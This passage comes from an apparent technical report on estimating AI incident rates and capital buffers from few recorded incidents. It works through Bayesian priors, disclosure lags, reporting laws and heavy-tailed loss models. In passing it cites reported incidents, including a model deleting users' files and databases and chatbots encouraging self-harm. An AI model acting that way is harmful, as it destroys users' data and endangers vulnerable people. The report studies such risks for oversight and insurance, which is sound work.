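| 100% | 1.8% | $9 million |
| 50% | 11.9% | $11 million |
| 100% or 20%, equally likely | 24.0% | $12 million |
| 0% | 50.0% | $13 million |

If detection is perfect, the quiet year lowers the buffer from $13 million to $9 million. If the operator can't detect incidents, the year provides no information and the buffer stays at $13 million. The third row accounts for uncertainty in q by averaging over its possible values, as the earlier examples did for the rate. Using a single q of 60%, the mean of 100% and 20%, would give only $11 million. The empty record also raises the probability of poor detection from 50% to 76%.

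More years of the same record won't fully solve the problem, because the count depends only on the product of r and q. An operator needs separate evidence about detection. It can stage incidents and count how many its monitoring catches, or have a second team search the same logs by a different method.

Mengesha and colleagues handle this uncertainty more roughly, using a best guess of the true number and an uncertainty factor u. They assume a 95% chance that the true number lies between the guess divided by u and the guess multiplied by u. The true number can't be lower than the recorded number, so they cut the distribution off there. If an operator has recorded three incidents, guesses that six occurred and sets u at 3, the range is 2 to 18 before the cutoff, which removes values below 3. They offer no formal method for choosing u, so the result depends on how well the analyst judges the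 source.

### Incidents that become public late or never

Public counts also lag, because a company may know about an incident for months before disclosing it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google confirmed three incidents from May only in mid-September, although Irregular says it had notified the relevant companies in late July. A count of Google's incidents based on public statements at the end of August would have missed all three. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a batch that OpenAI released that same week, with the earliest incident dating from the previous October. After the outside researchers published their findings on the wiki incident, OpenAI acknowledged for the first time that it had not disclosed the incident.

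For recent months, then, q is lower than it will eventually be. Insurers routinely handle this by reserving money for claims incurred but not yet reported. If past experience suggests that half of all incidents become public within six months, two known incidents from six months ago imply a total of about four.

Two public databases collect AI incidents mainly from the news. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions, had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 associated reports in October 2025. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards to label news stories, and gives AI-written explanations for the labels. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an incident entry that covers users around the world, and its *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*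 (2025) is a hazard entry.

One entry in an incident database can represent many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which they estimate represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the twelve were broad accounts rather than single events, and three others described safety tests. The researchers also warn that news-based databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English and tend to miss harm that is slow or widespread.

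Self-driving cars are a rare case where press-based counts can be checked against a mandatory record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports in a month.

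The two monthly series are only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Reports reach the database after an average of 170 days, but this delay doesn't explain the mismatch, since shifting one series by up to six months raises the correlation to at most 0.199, which is not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as rare occurrence or rapid expansion. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although California had at least one reported collision in every month.

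Some of this disagreement comes from what each source counts. The state's record includes collisions too minor for the news, while the database also covers other states and cars with a human supervisor. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span only 74, so its exact percentages may be unreliable. We can't take a value of q for other kinds of AI incident from this study, but it gives strong reason not to infer changes in risk from monthly press counts.

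### Estimating exposure when nobody publishes it

An operator can measure its own activity from its logs. To add other companies' incidents to its own short record, it also needs a measure of their activity, and few companies publish one as useful as miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using direct measurements where they exist, combining partial sources where they don't, and otherwise asking experts for a range. They recommend giving no estimate if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest.

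The substitutes can be only loosely related to the activity. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues count the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given to eight popular tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. Stars give some indication of interest in the tools, but not of how many fake videos each user makes.

Trout and colleagues build a broader usage index from the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on AI models. They compare it with an incident index that combines news reports, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety disclosures. Between 2023 and 2025, usage grew about 19-fold and incidents about fourfold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one data source gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

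That is fairly good evidence that recorded incidents grew more slowly than usage, but much weaker evidence that AI became safer. The press may lose interest in incidents as they become routine, which would lower q. Trout and colleagues suspect that such under-reporting is substantial, and they say their data cannot give an absolute rate. Setting a buffer requires an absolute rate, so an operator who has only the trend still has to get the rate from a record with measured exposure.

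### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reports should raise q, but the laws in place by late 2026 will add less to the public record than one might expect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act capture only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires public disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

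The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report theirs to the EU's AI Office. But Mengesha and colleagues find no requirement to combine or publish these reports. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, also reports that an amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, the wider of the two categories, to December 2027 and August 2028.

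The laws may do more to improve developers' own records, since a company has to find an incident before it can report one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI has also voluntarily committed to publicly disclosing straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases can take longer.

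How much a reporting scheme adds depends on its design. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include enforcement and whether reporters are anonymous among the features a designer has to decide on. Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, and they urge insurers to pool their data. Pooled incident data would help most if each company also reported its exposure, as self-driving companies do in California.

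New rules also make it harder to compare one year with the next. If incidents in 2027 are twice as likely to reach the record as those in 2026, the count will double even if the systems don't change. An operator that uses both years should give each its own value of q so that it doesn't mistake better reporting for a higher incident rate.

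## From a few incidents to a range of possible rates

An operator that knows how many incidents occurred in a given amount of activity can work out a range of plausible incident rates, then use that range to decide how many future incidents to prepare for. Anthropic's July review initially found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs. Suppose the company planned another 141,006 runs under the same conditions, although the real conditions differ because it has since cut off live web access. For now, we treat all runs as alike and all incidents as independent.

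### Updating the rate

Let λ be the unknown number of incidents per unit of exposure, where one unit is 141,006 runs. Under the Poisson formula, the probability that the operator records n incidents in exposure E is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λE).

The gamma distribution suits this problem because its density has the same form. It is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), where a and b are numbers the operator chooses. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, and the product is another gamma distribution:

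prior (a, b) → posterior (a + n, b + E)

A gamma prior therefore works as if the operator had already seen a incidents in an exposure of b.

The next step is to average the Poisson forecast over the posterior. Write α for a + n, β for b + E, and m for the exposure ahead. The chance of exactly k future incidents is

P(k) = ∫ [e^(−λm) (λm)^k / k!] × [β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)] dλ

= Γ(α + k) / (Γ(α) k!) × (β / (β + m))^α × (m / (β + m))^k

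where the integral runs over all positive rates and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. This is the negative binomial distribution. Its mean is αm/β, and its variance is the mean multiplied by 1 + m/β. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so the extra factor comes entirely from not knowing the rate. Lenders use the same mixture in a model called CreditRisk+, to which Zoutendijk adds a Bayesian extension in *Modelling Low Default Portfolios* (Zoutendijk, 2018).

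A common starting point is the Jeffreys prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 0. After three incidents, α is 3.5 and β is 1, and the exposure ahead is also 1. The chance of no incidents is (1/2)^3.5, or 8.8%. Multiplying the chance of k incidents by (3.5 + k) / (2(k + 1)) gives the chance of k + 1, which a spreadsheet can do in one column. The chance of more than 15 incidents is 0.125% and the chance of more than 16 is 0.071%, so the 99.9% buffer is 16 incidents.

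The plug-in buffer, which treats the rate as exactly 3, is 10. Under the predictive distribution, the chance of more than 10 incidents is 1.9%, over 60 times the plug-in estimate, and the buffer rises to 16. Little of the increase comes from the prior, which raises the average from 3 to 3.5. A known rate of 3.5 would need a buffer of 11. The other five incidents are due to the operator's uncertainty about the rate.

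The same calculation gives these 99.9% buffers, in incidents, when the exposure ahead equals the exposure behind:

| Incidents recorded | Plug-in rate | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | 95% upper bound on the rate, plugged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 | 21 | 29 | 30 | 31 |

The plug-in figure fails completely in the first row, because an operator with no incidents would hold no buffer. Engineers have the same problem with electricity grids. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often power sources in Britain trip, or disconnect suddenly. A source with no trips in four years would get a plug-in rate of zero and drop out of the risk calculation, however large it was. The study keeps such sources in the calculation by using a gamma prior.

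### Ten times as much activity ahead

AI use can grow quickly, so future exposure may be far larger than past exposure. The following buffers assume it is ten times as large.

| Incidents recorded | Plug-in rate | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | 95% upper bound on the rate, plugged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57 | 72 | 48 |
| 3 | 48 | 126 | 135 | 106 |

After three incidents, the plug-in buffer falls from 10 per unit of exposure to 4.8, while the predictive buffer falls only from 16 to 12.6. The operator is in the same position as the one whose hundred customers shared an unknown rate. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives the limit:

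(relative spread)² = β/(αm) + 1/α

Only the first term shrinks as m grows, so the relative spread can't fall below 53% when α is 3.5. An operator that held the plug-in buffer of 48 would have a 21% chance of exceeding it.

The last column uses a 95% upper bound on the rate, but a fixed bound can't replace the full calculation. With equal exposure, it gives a buffer of 18, slightly more cautious than the predictive buffer of 16. With tenfold exposure, it gives 106 when 126 are needed, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.4% instead of 0.1%. The bound leaves out the 5% of cases with the highest rates. The allowance for bad luck makes up for that omission when there is little activity ahead, but not when there is a lot.

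### Two priors that are meant to say little

The uniform prior (a = 1, b = 0) gives every rate equal weight. It is easy to explain, and its upper limits equal the classical confidence bounds for a Poisson rate. After three incidents, the 95% upper limit is 7.75. The prior's weakness is that the result depends on how the rate is expressed. An operator that gives equal weight to every value of years per incident would get a different answer from one that gives equal weight to every value of incidents per year.

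The Jeffreys prior, with a density proportional to 1/√λ, removes this problem because the rule behind it gives the same conclusions on either scale. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that some regulatory guidance suggests this prior. It seems the better choice of the two for a first calculation.

Neither is really neutral when no incidents have been observed, because α then equals a and the shape of the posterior comes entirely from the prior. With b at zero, raising a from 0.1 to 1 raises the buffer for equal exposure from 5 to 9 incidents. The buffer falls to zero as a approaches zero. After three incidents, the same change in a raises the buffer only from 15 to 17.

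A long record without incidents helps more than a short one. After ten years without incidents, the Jeffreys and uniform priors both give a buffer of two incidents for the next year, provided that the systems stayed the same throughout.

### How lenders handle portfolios without defaults

Banks had to solve this problem for loans to governments, other banks and large companies, where defaults are very rare. The Basel rules require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, and a larger one where the data are worse. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed taking the margin from an upper confidence bound.

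Their example has 800 borrowers in three grades, with 100 in the best grade, and no defaults. The best grade can't be riskier than the other two, so the most cautious assumption is that all 800 borrowers are equally risky. The bound is then the highest default probability p at which a year without defaults still has a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is the confidence level:

p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/800)

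This gives 0.09% at a confidence level of 50%, 0.37% at 95% and 0.86% at 99.9%. The bound varies almost tenfold, and the bank can't determine from the data which level to choose. Pluto and Tasche say only that levels below 95% seem more appropriate. With three defaults among the same 800 borrowers, the bounds run from 0.46% to 1.62%, so the choice of level matters much less.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of interval to the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. It also calculates lower bounds, which an operator can use to reject a prior that concentrates on rates below them.

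Tasche later removed the need to choose a confidence level. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* proves that, for independent defaults, the upper confidence bounds equal posterior limits under a prior slightly more pessimistic than the uniform one. The bank can then use the posterior average as its estimate. For k defaults among n borrowers, this average is (k + 1)/(n + 1), compared with (k + 1)/(n + 2) under the uniform prior. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, both formulas give 0.20%, which lies between the 50% and 75% confidence bounds. The assumption of independence affects the estimate far more than the choice between these priors. With an asset correlation of 18%, the estimate under the uniform prior rises from 0.20% to 1.70%.

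Both methods end with a single number, which is what the Basel formula takes. An AI operator has no reason to reduce the range of possible rates to one number. After three incidents, the posterior average under the uniform prior is 4. Plugging that into the Poisson formula gives a buffer of 11, while the full predictive distribution gives 17.

### Borrowing knowledge from experts and similar systems

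An operator often knows something about its incident rate before it has any incidents. The economist Nicholas Kiefer proposed that banks with few defaults ask experts for their beliefs about the default rate and turn the answers into a prior. Using a prior avoids having to choose a confidence level, though Tasche objects that this replaces one subjective choice with another.

The effect can be large. Suppose an engineer's view of an AI system is given the same weight as two incidents observed in two years of exposure, so a and b are both 2 and the expected rate is one incident a year. After a year with three incidents, the 99.9% buffer for the next year is 8, which is half the Jeffreys figure and below even the plug-in figure of 10. Tarashev's two priors for loans also gave very different buffers from identical data. If the engineer is right, the lower buffer is correct and the year was unlucky.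 But the operator should be able to say what experience justifies adding those two imaginary incidents to the data.

A prior based on records from similar systems is easier to check. The grid study sorts its power sources into six technology classes and gives each class its own prior. The class prior hardly affects the estimate for a connection with 53 recorded trips, but it determines nearly all of the estimate for a wind farm with none.

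Drug-safety researchers pool in a similar way. They compare the number of reports linking a drug to a side effect with the number they would expect if there were no link. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) describes a simple model in which every pair of drug and side effect has the same gamma prior, with a = b = 0.5. Three reports where one was expected give a raw ratio of 3, but the model's estimate is 3.5/1.5, or 2.3. This pull towards the shared average makes false alarms from tiny counts less likely. Researchers can also estimate the prior from all the pairs together, so that the strength of the pull depends on the data.

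Pooling goes wrong when the systems are less alike than they look, as it would have for the seven models in AISI's tests.

Even a small doubt about similarity greatly increases the evidence needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, which in their example is enough to support a claim about its safety there. If the developer is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the claim carries over without further driving. If the developer is 99% certain, the car needs to drive another 19 million miles in the second city without a fatality. If the developer is 80% certain, the car needs to drive 170 million.

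*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a limit to how much evidence from one setting can add to an assessment in another. In its example, a vehicle has passed 200 test scenarios in a new setting without failure, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new setting is no worse than the old one. With no evidence from the old setting, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the vehicle meets its target. A thousand failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise this to about 89.9%, and more add almost nothing.

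### Taking the worst prior one can defend

A complete prior contains more detail than anyone can justify. An engineer may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a failure rate is below some target, but no reason to spread the remaining 10% over higher rates in any particular way. The spread they invent hardly matters after many failures, but it may determine the result when none have been observed.

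Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers including Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao have developed for safety-critical software, requires an assessor to specify only the part of the prior they can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the least favorable answer.

Zhao and colleagues work this out for self-driving cars. The assessor has confidence θ that the fatality rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit p. After n miles without a fatality, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence in the claim is then

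θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−p)^n]

They set p at the rate for human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε at a hundredth of that. To reach 95% confidence, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles without a fatality, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. The classical method, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. Conservative inference can therefore require less evidence than the classical method, but only if the assessor starts with a strong and well-supported belief.

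The same idea works for a loss buffer. Suppose an operator can defend only the statement that it is 90% sure the rate is at most one incident a year, and it then has a year with no incidents. To find the buffer, we distribute the 90% among rates up to one a year, and the 10% among higher rates, in whatever way makes a large number of incidents next year most likely. This gives a buffer of 6 incidents. If the operator is only 50% sure, the buffer is 9. These are close to the Jeffreys and uniform figures of 8 and 9, which gives some support for using those priors when the record is empty.

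After three incidents, the method gives no finite buffer. The worst prior now puts the 90% probability at rates so close to zero that three incidents would be practically impossible. Observing three incidents therefore rules those rates out and leaves only the other 10%, which the prior can place at any rate, however high. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a general version of this result for software. If the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed reliability to zero, no matter how many successes were also observed. They argue that this is not too conservative, because it accurately reflects how little the assessor could defend.

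The operator can get a finite buffer by justifying more assumptions about the rate. If it can also argue that the rate is at least 0.1 and certainly no more than 10, the buffer after three incidents is 21. A known rate of exactly 10 would give the same buffer, so the operator's upper limit determines the result. Even with reasonable limits, the method requires a lot of evidence. In the software example, Salako and Muhammad find that it needs roughly ten times as many trials as a uniform prior does to support the same claim.

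Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a confidence bound differs from the worst prior for an expected failure rate, and that using one in place of the other leads to optimistic results. Crude records can also lead to optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Even assessors who try to use such logs conservatively may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An operator should therefore record the type of each incident from the start.

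### What laboratory tests can add

Rare failures are hard to measure even when developers can run a model many thousands of times before release. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example in which a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A run of 2,000 attempts typically produces no failures, either before or after safety training, so the developer can't tell whether the training helped. Counting failures directly takes a few hundred thousand attempts.

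ALE, published in October 2026, estimates the rate of a rare failure by making the failure common, measuring its rate, and extrapolating back to the original model. Safety training changes the probability that the model assigns to each next piece of text. The method reverses that change and exaggerates the reversal until failures are frequent, using a scan that needs no grading to find a suitable strength. The researchers then grade 1,024 outputs at that strength and use the probabilities of the text in the failures to calculate how fast the failure rate falls as the exaggeration is reduced. Extending that trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate for the original model.

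They checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. The typical error was a factor of 1.4, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three. Among the longer programs, one estimate was about an eighth of the true count and another was five times too high. All the tests used one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

An operator can turn this accuracy into a prior. A gamma distribution whose shape parameter a is about 2.7 has roughly 90% of its probability within a factor of three of its average, close to the 37 out of 41. A laboratory estimate this good therefore gives about as much information as seeing two or three incidents. Suppose the estimate is one incident per 100,000 runs, and the operator has had 100,000 runs without an incident and plans 100,000 more. The 99.9% buffer is 6 incidents with this prior, compared with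 8 under the Jeffreys prior.

That assumes the laboratory rate applies in use, which is a much bigger assumption than that the method is accurate. A coding failure becomes an incident only if it causes harm, so the operator also has to estimate how often that happens. The inputs in use will differ from those in the laboratory. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a related method and find that an innocent rewording of a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Repeating a request also raises the chance of getting at least one harmful answer. One model they tested gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

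Developers can narrow the gap by testing on realistic inputs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes giving a new model the contexts of realistic conversations before release. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), compares the predicted rates of misbehavior with the rates that followed. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases, but when the rate changed less, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9. The previous model's record is therefore a decent prior when little changes, but an operator can't know beforehand how much will change. Outside researchers usually have only public conversations to test on, and OpenAI warns that older ones may not show the same failures, or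 the same rates, as current private use.

Rare kinds of input are the hardest to allow for. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined a method that uses the riskiest inputs in a small test set to forecast how risky the riskiest input in deployment will be. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. They also proved that the method can fail badly when deployment contains a kind of input missing from the test set.

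If the rate in use could be ten times higher or lower than the rate in testing, that uncertainty is much larger than the method's own error. Combining the two gives an uncertainty of about a factor of thirteen. The matching gamma prior has an a of about 0.8, so the laboratory estimate carries less weight than one observed incident.

### Telling when the prior sets the answer

For a prior with b above zero, the posterior average is a weighted average of the recorded rate and the prior rate:

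(a + n)/(b + E) = [E/(b + E)] × (n/E) + [b/(b + E)] × (a/b)

In the engineer's example, E is 1 and b is 2, so the record gets a third of the weight and the engineer's belief gets two thirds. For the Jeffreys and uniform priors, b is zero, so the useful comparison is between a and n.

The average can hide what happens in the tail, so the operator should also recompute the buffer under several priors it is willing to defend. Statisticians call a result robust if the highest and lowest answers are close. For three incidents and equal exposure, the Jeffreys and uniform priors give buffers of 16 and 17, which are close enough for most purposes. Adding the engineer's prior widens the range to between 8 and 17. The buffer then depends mainly on whether the operator believes the engineer, so the operator should report the whole range and explain its choice.

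A third check can show that a prior is wrong. Before updating, the operator calculates how likely its record was under the prior. Under the engineer's prior, the chance of three or more incidents in a year was 11%, so three incidents are not very surprising.

Suppose a laboratory test predicts 0.1 incidents a year and the operator trusts it to within a factor of three, so that a is 2.7 and b is 27. Then three incidents happen in the first year. Updating the prior gives a buffer of 3 for the next year, no more than the operator has just experienced. But under the original prior, a year with three or more incidents had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance. It is much more likely that the test missed something about real use, so the operator should return to a wider prior, such as the Jeffreys prior, which gives a buffer of 16.

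## Estimating loss sizes from a few losses

To convert a buffer of 16 incidents into a sum of money, the operator needs to know what an incident costs. In the examples so far, every incident has cost the same. Real losses vary widely, and an operator that has had three incidents has only three losses from which to judge how large the next one could be.

### Three losses and an unknown average

Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution, in which larger losses are steadily rarer. If the average loss is θ, a loss exceeds x with probability e^(−x/θ). An operator that knew θ could set this probability to 0.1% and solve for x, which gives 6.9 times the average.

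An operator that doesn't know θ needs a prior. A common choice is a density proportional to 1/θ, which is scale-invariant: the conclusions are the same whether the operator keeps its accounts in dollars or in euros. After n losses that add up to S, the posterior is proportional to θ^(−n−1) × e^(−S/θ). Averaging e^(−x/θ) over it gives

P(next loss > x) = ∫ θ^(−n−1) e^(−(S+x)/θ) dθ / ∫ θ^(−n−1) e^(−S/θ) dθ = (S / (S + x))^n

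because the upper integral equals Γ(n)/(S + x)^n and the lower one Γ(n)/S^n. For large x, this probability falls in proportion to x^(−n). The exponential tail has become a power law, and its exponent is the number of losses observed.

Setting the probability to 0.1% gives a 99.9% loss of n × (1000^(1/n) − 1) times the observed average. Other confidence levels work the same way. The results below are in multiples of the average loss.

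| Level | Average known | 10 losses observed | 3 losses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 10.0 | 27.0 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 15.1 | 61.6 |

Uncertainty about the average changes the shape of the tail as well as moving it outwards. With three losses, it multiplies the figure at the 90% level by 1.5 and the figure at the 99.99% level by 6.7, whereas the two factors would be equal if the tail only moved outwards. If an operator held 6.9 times the average of its three losses, about one later loss in 36 would exceed the buffer, instead of the one in a thousand expected if that average were exact.

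After a single loss, the exponent is 1, the 99.9% figure is 999 times that loss, and the predictive average is infinite. With no losses, the calculation gives no answer, so an operator has to get its loss sizes from another source. For incident counts, by contrast, the Jeffreys prior still gave a buffer of eight incidents for an empty record.

### Losses that are heavy-tailed to begin with

The exponential distribution is a mild assumption about how large losses can get. The part of banking closest to AI incidents is operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. Banks' records of these losses contain many small ones and a few enormous ones.

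Shevchenko (2008), in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*, tested the predictive method on simulated losses of this kind. A year had ten losses on average, and their sizes were lognormal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. The true 99.9% yearly loss was 4.9 thousand units. One simulated history gave these estimates, also in thousands:

| Years of data | Losses | Plug-in estimate | Predictive estimate |
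|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 101 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 150 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 391 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 4,003 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The first 43 losses happened to be small. Allowing for uncertainty more than doubled the estimate, but it was still less than half the true figure. A predictive buffer allows for unlucky samples on average, but the operator can't use it to find out whether its own sample is unlucky. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2009) reports that, in its writers' experience, banks typically ignored this uncertainty when they calculated capital.

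Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large observations, offers a more general model. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a loss exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here s sets the scale, ξ sets the shape, and 1/ξ is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. The predictive distribution in the exponential example has this form, with s equal to the average loss and ξ equal to 1/n, so three losses gave it a tail index of 3.

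Measured losses can have much heavier tails than that. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates from many fields. The estimated tail index is between 0.7 and 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents.

Small differences in the tail index have large effects on the estimated size of extreme losses. In the simplest version of the model, the Pareto distribution, a loss above a threshold L exceeds x with probability (x/L)^(−index). The 99.9% loss is then L × 1000^(1/index), which is 10 times the threshold for an index of 3, about 316 times for 1.2, and about 19,300 times for 0.7.

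### Why a few points barely constrain the tail

Analysts with plenty of data estimate the index from only the largest losses, often the top 1% to 5%. An operator with three or ten losses has too few to select such a group, so it has to assume that all of them belong to the tail.

Suppose an operator records every loss above $100,000 and has had three, of $125,000, $200,000 and $800,000. The natural logarithm of the ratio of each loss to the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(tail index). The three logarithms add up to T = 3.0, so the best estimate of the index is 3/3.0 = 1.0, and the plug-in 99.9% loss is about $100 million.

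Shevchenko shows that with a flat prior, the posterior for the index is a gamma distribution with shape n + 1 and rate T. The table gives results for this record and for longer records with the same estimated index.

| Losses | 90% range for the tail index | 99.9% loss across that range | Predictive 99.9% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 to 2.6 | $1.4 million to $380 billion | $104 billion |
| 10 | 0.62 to 1.7 | $5.9 million to $7.3 billion | $620 million |
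| 100 | 0.85 to 1.2 | $35 million to $340 million | $119 million |

The $104 billion figure depends almost entirely on the prior, so it is not a reliable estimate of an operator's next disaster. If the operator replaces the flat prior with the scale-invariant one, the earlier result applies to the logarithms, and the 99.9% logarithm is 27 times the average logarithm. That converts to a loss of about $51 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. Two ordinary priors, both meant to assume little, therefore give figures that differ by a factor of about half a million. When losses may be heavy-tailed, three observations don't determine a 99.9% figure, and ten still leave it uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand.

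An upper confidence bound on the 99.9% loss depends heavily on the confidence level chosen. In the three-loss example, the bound is $14 billion at 90% confidence and $380 billion at 95%. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) prefers the predictive figure partly because the bound requires this second confidence level, and the usual 95% may not be enough when the target is 99.9%.

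### When the average loss is infinite

A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less has no finite average, because very large losses are not rare enough to offset their size. For the operator with three losses, the posterior probability that the index is in this range is 35%.

Shevchenko points out that any such probability makes the average of the predictive distribution infinite, and suggests a prior that allows only values above 1. But the average loss, L × index/(index − 1), grows without limit as the index approaches 1, and a prior that reaches all the way down to 1 still gives an infinite average. The operator therefore has to keep the index some margin above 1, and the resulting estimate depends on that margin. In the example, each tenfold reduction in a small margin raises the expected loss by roughly $240,000.

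Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Neslehova (2006) drew attention to what infinite-mean models imply for bank capital, including the effect on diversification, in *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk*. Chen and Wang set out several of the consequences. The VaR stays finite, but expected shortfall can be infinite. Averaging the whole tail, which gave expected shortfall its advantage for rare losses, makes it useless when that average is infinite. The average of the recorded losses is also a poor guide, because it tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

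Pooling can also increase the total buffer needed. For independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, Chen and Wang report a proof that the VaR of the combined loss is at least as large as the sum of the separate VaRs, at every confidence level. With a tail index of 0.7, the 99.9% buffer for two such losses combined is about 2.7 times the buffer for one. A mutual insurer for AI companies would therefore need more capital than its members would hold separately, unless it capped its payout per loss.

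Limits on loss size are realistic, because no company can lose more than it owns. They make the average loss finite but largely determine its value. With an index of 0.7 and a threshold of $100,000, the average is about $5 million with a limit of $1 billion and about $10 million with a limit of $10 billion. The 99.9% VaR for a single loss is $1.9 billion without a limit, so only a limit below that changes it. After three losses with an unknown index, the predictive VaR is larger than almost any company could pay, so a buffer based on it would require everything the company has.

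### Weitzman's argument and the replies

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that limited data can make society's expected harm unbounded, as well as a company's expected loss. He was writing about global warming and put the chance of eventual warming above 20°C at around 1%, though he called such figures extremely crude.

He starts with a general version of the exponential example. Suppose we observe n values of a quantity but don't know its scale, s, which controls how widely it varies. If we use a scale-invariant prior proportional to s^(−k), the predictive density has a power-law tail with exponent n + k, even when the distribution has a thin tail for any known s. The exponential example is the case k = 1, where the density has exponent n + 1 and the probability of exceeding x has exponent n.

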